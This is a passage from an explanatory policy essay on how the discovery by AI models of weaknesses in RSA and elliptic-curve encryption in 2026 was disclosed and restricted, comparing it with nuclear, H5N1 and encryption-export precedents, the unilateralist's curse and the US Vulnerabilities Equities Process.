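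Neither the companies nor the American agencies named the affected algorithms, so specialists tried to identify them. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, said the company had received a briefing and that people should assume the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves. Soghoian reports two narrower guesses. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used encryption library, inferred from the algorithms the NSA had flagged that someone might have found a way to attack 256-bit elliptic curves with ordinary computers. Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had called one such curve, P-256, "broken", but warned that cryptographers use the word differently from most people.

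VandeHei reports that the companies have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. This is compatible with Schneier's report, since cryptographers may call a scheme broken when an attack needs less computation than expected, even if it is still too much to carry out. None of these accounts is official. If Valsorda is right, the NSA partly gave the secret away by listing what to remove. The director of Los Alamos had seen the same danger in the Pennsylvania manuscript.

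Investors also had to guess. According to Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies fell sharply and shares in cybersecurity companies rose. Bitcoin owners authorise payments with signatures that use a 256-bit elliptic curve, so a weakness in that curve could let thieves forge them. Caputo and colleagues describe the statements of 5 December as a coordinated attempt to calm people after a week of apparently mixed messages.

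### The reported pause and the proposed rules

The companies have publicly confirmed only some restrictions. In their joint statement, they said they had restricted who could see the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They said they were also adding safeguards to stop their models, including those they use internally, from helping to develop attacks on widely used encryption. They did not mention a pause in research.

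Reports of a pause come from unnamed sources. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request (*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, Geo News, 2026). They said Google's work had effectively stopped in November, and one said Anthropic's had been on hold since October. Anthropic could still publish earlier work, such as the lattice results. VandeHei also heard that the administration had asked for a pause, but could not tell whether every company had agreed.

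The same two people told Reuters that the NSA was considering further rules and had shared them with the companies:

- People in the AI industry would need US security clearances to do sensitive work on cryptography.
- The NSA would get a first look at any significant findings from AI-backed code-breaking.
- Companies would limit the ability of commercial users to find weaknesses in encryption algorithms.

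Anthropic and OpenAI say they are already doing the last of these. Reuters could not establish whether the government meant to make the rules compulsory, how widely they would apply or who would enforce them, and the NSA did not respond to its questions. A compulsory first look would remove the choice authors had under the NSA's voluntary review scheme of 1981. Reuters judged that a clearance requirement would be the strictest American limit on cryptographic technology since the export controls of the 1990s.

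VandeHei reports that the NSA already examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows their release, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. The article doesn't name those models, so outsiders cannot check whether the administration had good reasons.

### Arguments for and against restricting the research

The companies argue that testing their models' ability to break codes before release gives defenders time to act. On this view, they should keep looking for weaknesses, tell the government and withhold the methods while people replace the affected encryption. They also cite Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, for the view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Endorsing that view is odd if they willingly paused their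 own research, and Reuters took the statement as a hint of tension with the NSA.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sounded more content with the government's role. On a podcast broadcast on 6 December, he called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to decide "who sees what when". Officials know more than a company about which foreign governments might exploit a weakness and which American systems depend on the encryption. But Altman's argument is a better case for government control over disclosure than for stopping the research.

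The distinction between delaying disclosure and halting research is central to *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026). Goldwasser accepts delays when people need time to assess a discovery and protect themselves, and welcomes closer work between AI companies and security agencies. But people trust encryption because researchers have tried hard to break it and failed, so halting those attempts would leave them with less reason to trust it. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products and so has a commercial interest, which the article discloses.

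Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that the NSA's effort would fail because foreign companies could do the research that Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. In the earlier article he also raised the possibility that the NSA already knew about the weaknesses and had kept them secret to exploit them. He has no evidence of this, and he notes that the government's process for deciding whether to reveal security flaws probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of encryption. The NSA's call for faster migration is some evidence against the idea that it still wants everyone to use the weak algorithms.

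In *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, Castro (2026) adds the example of Matt Blaze, a computer scientist who found a serious flaw in the government's Clipper chip in the 1990s. Under a clearance rule, someone outside government might not be allowed to look for such flaws with AI.

The rule would burden non-American researchers most. AI companies employ foreign experts around the world, and would have to seek exemptions for them or confine key work to American staff. One of Reuters's sources said some foreign cryptographers might have their own work classified and lose the right to see it. The Atomic Energy Act had the same effect on scientists without clearances, but nuclear weapons research was already mostly done inside government. A leading AI company that excluded its foreign staff could lose some of the people best able to judge what its models had found.

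There is still a case for the pause. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials fear China could steal the companies' work, and it couldn't steal attacks the companies hadn't developed. If rivals are years behind, a pause could protect people while they replace old encryption. But one of Reuters's sources said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. On those figures, a long pause would use up most of the American lead without making existing findings harder to steal.

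### How long people will be exposed

In the earlier calculation, *F* was the time defenders need if researchers publish, *D* was how much secrecy delays defenders beyond that, and *L* was how long it delays attackers. Here the defence already exists, so *F* is mostly the time people take to install it.

| Who has to move | Target | Time from December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | First half of 2027 | Up to about seven months |
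| Google | 2029, before the latest warning | Up to three years |
| US agencies' most important systems | 2030 for keys, 2031 for signatures | Up to four or five years |
| US agencies' other systems | 2035 | Up to nine years |

*NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) gives the Google date. The federal dates come from Matishak and Martin's account of an executive order that President Trump signed in June. Otto gives 2030 as the federal deadline for finishing the whole move. Reuters reports that Google has since sped up again. Many small companies have no date, and some equipment will need new hardware.

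Nobody outside the companies and the government can estimate *L* well. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months of each other, which suggests that any group with a similar model could find them too. Attackers also now know that weaknesses exist, and they can use published guesses to decide where to look. A capable state might therefore need only months to find them, while ordinary criminals may have to wait until someone publishes an attack or a model that can find one.

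*D* is easier to limit than it was for the H5N1 papers. An organisation can replace its encryption without knowing how to break the old kind, so a public warning gives most defenders what they need while the method stays secret. But most of them had no warning before 2 December. On 27 October, NIST published *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), with a timetable that allowed vulnerable algorithms until 2035, according to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026). Soghoian reports that NIST was promising a faster timetable five weeks later. VandeHei says the companies had told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of NIST, about their progress. If they had done so by October, the center already knew of a reason to hurry when another part of NIST published the slower timetable.

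Suppose that the secrecy before the warning delayed the start of a bank's migration by four months, and that the bank needs three years to replace its encryption. The four months are a guess, because the companies have withheld their dates. If the companies had published the method at once, the bank would have been exposed for three years. With secrecy, it is exposed for two years and four months if a hostile state takes a year to find the weakness, but for three years and one month, slightly longer than with publication, if the state takes three months. In both cases the bank is exposed for more than two years, and it would gain far more from faster migration than from a few extra months of secrecy.

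The calculation also leaves out messages that attackers have already recorded. The NSA warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to decrypt once they can. New encryption cannot protect a message that someone copied last year, so each month without a warning gave attackers another month of messages to decrypt later. This was a strong reason to warn people early, even without giving details. This reason does not apply to signatures in the same way, because an attacker has to forge them while people still accept them.

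Now that the warning is public, withholding the methods harms defenders less. They still struggle to decide what to replace first, and Valsorda, whose library many programs use, apparently had to guess from the NSA's list. If only some elliptic curves are weak, an organisation might switch temporarily to something else. The NSA suggests 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap where post-quantum encryption isn't yet possible. Naming the affected algorithms would help such organisations plan, but it would also tell attackers which ones to study. Since Schneier and Valsorda have already published their guesses, the government may have less to lose by confirming them than it did on 2 December.

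The speed of migration makes a general pause in code-breaking research harder to justify. Organisations are hurrying to adopt the lattice standards, and the November results showed that AI can find unexpected weaknesses in the mathematics behind them. If there is a practical attack on ML-KEM, it is best discovered before the internet depends on it. A pause confined to RSA and elliptic curves would let researchers keep testing the lattice standards, but Reuters's sources describe Google's cryptography research as at a standstill, with no exception for such testing.

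## Who decides, and when

Anthropic and OpenAI consulted the American government about what to disclose in December 2026, but nobody has said who made the final decision. In other cases, a single physicist, a journal, a judge or a funding agency decided. The table compares what each can know and do.

| Decision-maker | What they know best | What they gain or lose by disclosure | What they can enforce | Who or what can overrule them |
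|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual researchers | The result and how hard it was to get | Gain credit and jobs | Only their own silence | Employers, funders, the state, or a rival who publishes |
| Groups of researchers | What several laboratories can do | Gain credit, or lose it to outsiders if they wait | Peer pressure | Any member who leaves |
| Journal editors | The manuscript and the referees' views | Gain a notable paper | Rejection by their own journal | Another journal, or export officials |
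| Expert boards | The data, and sometimes secret briefings | Little directly, though members often work in the field | Usually nothing beyond advice | The officials who asked for the advice |
| Companies | Their own unreleased models and findings | Gain sales or reputation, but may lose a lead | Access to their products | Governments, or a rival's release |
| Security agencies | Foreign threats and their own methods | Lose intelligence | Penalties where a statute allows them, otherwise requests | The President, Congress and the courts |
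| Funders | The proposal, before the work starts | Gain results, and risk blame for accidents | Loss of money | Congress, or another source of money |
| Courts | What the two sides show them | Nothing directly | Injunctions and punishment | Higher courts, new laws, or publication elsewhere |

The people who understand a result best often have the most to gain from publishing it, yet American rules have relied on them to warn of its dangers. Under an executive order of April 1982, anyone with a federal grant had to protect results that they believed needed classifying. Wallerstein observes that this put the first judgement "squarely on the grantee". Judges have much less at stake, but they depend on the evidence presented to them.

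Moving a decision to another body tends to change the outcome, because researchers and editors lean towards publication, security agencies lean towards secrecy, and a company may lean either way depending on what it sells.

Most of these bodies also answer to a single country. The American board NSABB advised redacting the H5N1 papers. In *The fight over flu* (Fouchier, Osterhaus and Steinbruner, 2012), a collection of views in *Nature*, the virologists Ron Fouchier and Ab Osterhaus asked why one country should dominate a decision that affected health officials worldwide. In the same collection, the security scholar John Steinbruner argued that the World Health Organization should decide who could read the full papers and record what readers did with them. He expected security officials to vet scientists by citizenship, which could shut out countries where a pandemic might begin. But Kwok-Yung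 Yuen, a microbiologist in Hong Kong, where H5N1 first caused an outbreak in people, supported the American advice. He wanted laboratory directors in the WHO's network to be told the dangerous mutations in confidence.

### What moved the decision

| Case | Who first called for restraint | Who held the final say | What shifted authority | How long that took | What later loosened control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
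| Fission papers | Leo Szilard, 1935 | Breit's committee from 1940, the Army by 1943 | War in Europe | Five years to the committee, eight to the Army | The end of the war |
| Nuclear weapons data | General Groves, 1945 | The Atomic Energy Commission, or the President in disputes with the armed services | Hiroshima, then news of Soviet spying | One year | Demand for nuclear power, 1954 |
| Papers on codes | Joseph Meyer of the NSA, 1977 | Authors and journals | University researchers began designing ciphers | Four years, to the voluntary scheme of 1981 | More researchers, companies and countries entered the field |
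| Encryption exports | Federal officials, by 1977 | The State Department, then Commerce from 1996 | Foreign products and lost sales | Four years from the 40-bit agreement of 1992 | The same pressures, plus lawsuits, by 2000 |
| H5N1 papers | NSABB, 2011 | The journals, plus the Dutch government for one paper | Nothing; the board changed its advice | Under four months to the new advice | New data, and no way to share redacted details |
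| Gain-of-function experiments | A National Research Council committee, 2004 | The US government, for work it funds | The H5N1 papers, laboratory accidents, a presidential order | Eight years to federal review, ten to the pause, 22 to the ban | New rules ended the pause in 2017; nothing has loosened the ban |
| AI models | Demis Hassabis and Ilya Sutskever, 2016 | The developer, with growing government involvement | Models that find software flaws | Ten years | Copies of GPT-2, then other open models |
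| Encryption weaknesses found by AI | Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026 | Undisclosed | Weaknesses in encryption already in use | Months | Nothing so far |

Control over nuclear and biological research tightened mostly after a war, a spy scandal or an accident. After the accidents of 2014, the government paused experiments that had not been involved in them. Still, such events are somewhat informative, because war made it much more likely that someone would use a bomb, and forgotten vials of smallpox are evidence of how well laboratories follow their own rules.

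Evidence has seldom led to restrictions without an event of this kind. Fermi understood the physics of 1940 as well as Szilard did and still objected to secrecy. New data changed votes on NSABB in 2012, but the change was in favour of publication.

The AI cases of 2026 are the best counterexample. According to the University of Maryland's *Mythos Exposes a Bigger Problem in Critical Infrastructure Cyber Defense*, the administration called in the heads of five technology companies in early May, after Anthropic's Mythos Preview found thousands of serious software flaws. The administration proposed that developers submit models for vetting before release, as drug companies submit medicines. No disaster had forced the meeting. Software flaws may be unusually persuasive because a company can safely demonstrate an attack, which is impossible with a pandemic.

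Control has usually loosened when more people had the knowledge or wanted to use it. Foreign firms sold strong ciphers in the 1990s, and students rebuilt GPT-2 in 2019. But eight cases are too few to establish a rule, and a quiet transfer of authority is less likely to leave a public record than one that follows a scandal.

### Acting before the danger is clear

Specialists in technology policy call the timing problem the *Collingridge dilemma*, after David Collingridge, who described it in 1980. Early on, people can easily control a technology but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many people have it or depend on it that control is difficult or impossible.

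Research is easier to keep secret early, when few people are involved, but its danger is easier to judge later. Szilard faced both difficulties. In 1935 he had few people to persuade to keep quiet, but the chain reactions he had in mind could not work. By April 1939 he had measured the neutrons from fission, but Joliot had measured them too. Funders of gain-of-function research face the same problem when they judge a proposal.

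One response is to prefer decisions that people can reverse. This seems to favour secrecy, because withholding a paper is easier to undo than publishing it. But in practice secrecy is also hard to undo unless someone has the duty to reconsider it. GCHQ kept public-key encryption secret for two decades after outsiders had published it, and the weak ciphers of the 1990s outlasted the export rules that produced them.

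People can also agree on a procedure before they need it. Whittlestone and Ovadya thought the value of doing so depended on what AI researchers expected. If much more dangerous systems were coming soon, publication norms were worth developing even if current systems did not need them, but the effort was worth less if such systems were far off. Events suggest that starting early was right, but they also show its limits, because the 2019 debate was mostly about fake text and by 2026 the urgent decisions were about software flaws and encryption.

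### When any one group can publish

Suppose that five groups have made the same discovery and that publishing it would do more harm than good. Each group has a 20% chance of misjudging this and publishing. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. With ten groups, it is about 89%.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse and derive it from ordinary errors in estimation in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In their model, publication has a true value *V*, which is negative if it does net harm. Each group estimates *V* with a random error and publishes if its estimate is above zero. One group publishes a harmful result with probability 1 − *F*(−*V*), where *F* is the cumulative distribution of the errors, and at least one of *N* groups does so with probability 1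 − *F*(−*V*)ᴺ. If the errors are normally distributed, a 20% chance that one group publishes corresponds to a true value about 0.84 standard deviations below zero.

No group in the model is selfish, but the most optimistic one decides for everyone, as the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize. Real groups read the same papers and consult the same colleagues, so their mistakes overlap and the 67% figure is too high for them. If all five always made the same mistake, the chance would fall to 20%.

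Bostrom and colleagues suggest three remedies:

- *Share evidence and reasoning before deciding.* This may settle the disagreement, but it fails when the evidence is itself the hazard or when the groups cannot identify one another.
- *Allow for being the outlier.* A group should ask what its estimate is worth if everyone else has decided against publishing. In one version of the model, a group acting alone should publish whenever its estimate is above zero. If there are two groups, each should require an estimate of at least 0.54, and if there are four, at least 1.
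- *Defer to a rule or a vote, even while disagreeing with it.* Groups that cannot communicate can imagine how a vote would go.

The essay *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* also objects to the idea that the curse inherently affects all agents. But few people calculate such thresholds, so voting and deferring to institutions are more practical. In mid-1974, for example, American microbiologists agreed to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They kept to the agreement until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the work.

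Letting any single body forbid publication creates the opposite danger, that useful papers will be blocked. If five bodies must all approve a useful paper, and each independently has a 20% chance of wrongly objecting, the chance that at least one blocks it is also 67%. The next table compares voting rules for five independent bodies that each make the wrong choice 20% of the time.

| Approvals needed | Chance of publishing a harmful paper | Chance of blocking a useful paper |
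|---|---|---|
| One of five | 67% | 0.03% |
| Three of five | 6% | 6% |
| Four of five | 0.7% | 26% |
| Five of five | 0.03% | 67% |

A majority vote guards well against both publishing dangerous work and blocking useful work. For a result that could cause a catastrophe, requiring more than a majority to publish may be worth the useful papers it blocks. None of these rules helps if someone who loses the vote can publish anyway.

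Bostrom and colleagues concede that history often seems to favour people who defied their peers. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* treats this as an admission that the historical record does not support the principle Bostrom and colleagues propose. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people may remember defiance better when it turned out well, and that earlier scholars were perhaps so deferential that they benefited from some rashness. Modern science rewards being first, so the same rashness may now do more harm. The known cases of defiance over dangerous research do not settle this. Publishing the hydrogen bomb article or a copy of GPT-2 had no obvious disastrous result, but neither gave an ordinary reader the means to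 kill many people.

### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

The American government has a standing procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), for deciding what to do when its agencies learn of a software flaw that the maker does not know about. They can use the flaw for spying or report it so that the maker can fix it. "Equities" here means the interests at stake.

Officials wrote the rules in 2010 and kept them secret. Agencies did not follow them properly for the first few years, according to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*. The government revealed the process in 2014, while denying a news report that the NSA had known for two years about Heartbleed, a serious flaw in software that encrypts web traffic. The White House published a fuller charter in November 2017, after attackers used hacking tools the government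 had lost, The Washington Times (2017) reported. Scandal led to more openness in this case, though elsewhere it had mostly led to tighter control.

The process has five steps:

1. An agency describes the flaw to a secretariat, which the NSA runs, and recommends disclosing it or keeping it.
2. The secretariat has one business day to tell the other agencies, and they have five days to say how either choice would affect them.
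3. If the agencies cannot agree, a review board votes.
4. If the board chooses disclosure, the agency normally has seven business days to tell the maker.
5. If it chooses secrecy, it reconsiders a year later. If it learns that criminals or foreign states are using the flaw, it has one business day to decide again.

According to Threatpost, the board includes the CIA, the FBI and the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, Justice, State and Treasury. EPIC's *White House Vulnerability Review Charter Provides Process for Disclosing Tech Flaws* (2017) also lists the NSA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the White House budget office.

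Members weigh defence, intelligence and law enforcement, commerce, and relations with other countries. *Revamping the Vulnerabilities Equities Process* (Willcockson, 2021) quotes a more specific list that the White House published in 2014, which includes how widely people use the flawed system, how badly the government needs the intelligence, whether it could get the intelligence another way, and how likely someone else is to find the flaw. The last item is essentially counterfactual possession. The White House's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* makes disclosure the default unless there is an "overriding interest" in using the flaw. The board can also compromise, for example by telling some organisations how to protect themselves without revealing the flaw.

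*Vulnerabilities Equities Process Charter* (Sauter, 2017) reproduces a statement in which Rob Joyce, then the White House cybersecurity coordinator, defended keeping some security flaws secret. He called disclosing every flaw "tantamount to unilateral disarmament", because adversaries would keep the flaws they had found and American disclosures would probably not fix the same ones. His argument depends on how often two parties find the same flaw, and the government has published no figures on that. The argument becomes weaker if AI models tend to find the same flaws.

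Critics have four main complaints:

- *The figures say little.* ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* states that agencies disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal 2023, but not how many they kept. Officials had earlier claimed to disclose more than 90% of the flaws they reviewed. At that rate they would have kept at most four, but nobody outside can check. Nor do the intelligence agencies record how many of the 39 flaws the makers fixed.
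- *Some flaws never reach the board.* Agencies can exempt those they buy under a confidentiality agreement or receive from certain foreign partners.
- *Only government agencies vote.* Katie Moussouris, a former Microsoft security strategist, adds that there is no reliable formula for the risk. Even a software maker often does not know which medical devices or bank machines contain its code.
- *It is mostly policy.* Apart from the reporting requirement, a President can rewrite it, and bills to put it into law have failed. Mozilla (2017), which makes the Firefox browser, welcomed the charter but said that executive action could not ensure compliance or permanence.

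An agency can safely keep a software flaw secret only while it can prevent a leak, as the WannaCry attack of May 2017 shows. Willcockson recounts that the NSA had allegedly kept the flaw, in Microsoft's software, secret for years. It told Microsoft only when a leak of its attack tool seemed likely. Microsoft issued a patch, but many users had not installed it when attackers used the leaked tool.

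The number of flaws being discovered is now also a problem, because agencies can debate a few dozen a year one by one, but not thousands. Jason Healey and Michael Daniel argue in *After the Flood* (2026) that the process must change because AI is finding so many flaws. The government has also created Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for sharing such flaws, which the Treasury helps to manage (*AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, 2026). Experts interviewed for Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) said that official promises about it were overblown, though it could help organisations decide what to fix first.

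The VEP fits the encryption weaknesses of 2026 poorly. Its rules are designed for flaws that a product's maker can patch, but nobody owns the mathematics of elliptic curves, and thousands of organisations have to replace the encryption that relies on it.

### Review dates, appeals and independent members

Of the 39 flaws disclosed in fiscal 2023, the board had kept ten secret in earlier years. A yearly review therefore does change decisions, although nobody has said how long those ten stayed secret. Zero Day cites a RAND study of one privately sold set of flaws, most of which lasted at least seven years before anyone reported or accidentally removed them.

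The interval between reviews should depend on how quickly others are likely to catch up. A year may be reasonable for an obscure software flaw, but it is too long for a finding that a rival's AI model could reproduce in 90 days. If nobody acts by the review date, secrecy should lapse for most results, so that someone has to justify keeping it. Otherwise it can last for decades through neglect. But neglect might then release something dangerous, so details of a nuclear weapon or a pandemic virus should stay secret until someone approves their release.

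An appeal helps only someone who knows about the decision. George Davida knew of the secrecy order on his encryption device, though the Patent Office named no route of appeal. Agencies can appeal under the VEP, although in the 2010 rules the government blacked out even the name of the body that heard appeals. The software's users cannot appeal because they do not know that the flaw exists. A useful appeal would need a person with access to the secret whose job is to argue for those users, and the case should go to someone outside the agency that wants to keep the secret.

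Independent board members also need access to the classified evidence. The 1980 cryptography study group had to take the NSA's evidence on trust, whereas most members of the 1996 committee saw the classified material and still favoured wider use of encryption. But security clearances usually exclude foreigners, so a board whose members hold them can correct for an agency's interests more easily than for a country's.

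Who votes also affects the outcome. Bostrom and colleagues note that a vote limited to groups able to act leaves out those who never developed the ability because they judged the work too dangerous. A board of leading AI companies would have this bias. Adding people who would bear the harm, such as hospital managers or public health officials, would correct some of it. They would need time to understand each case, which is a reason to appoint them before there is a research result to judge.
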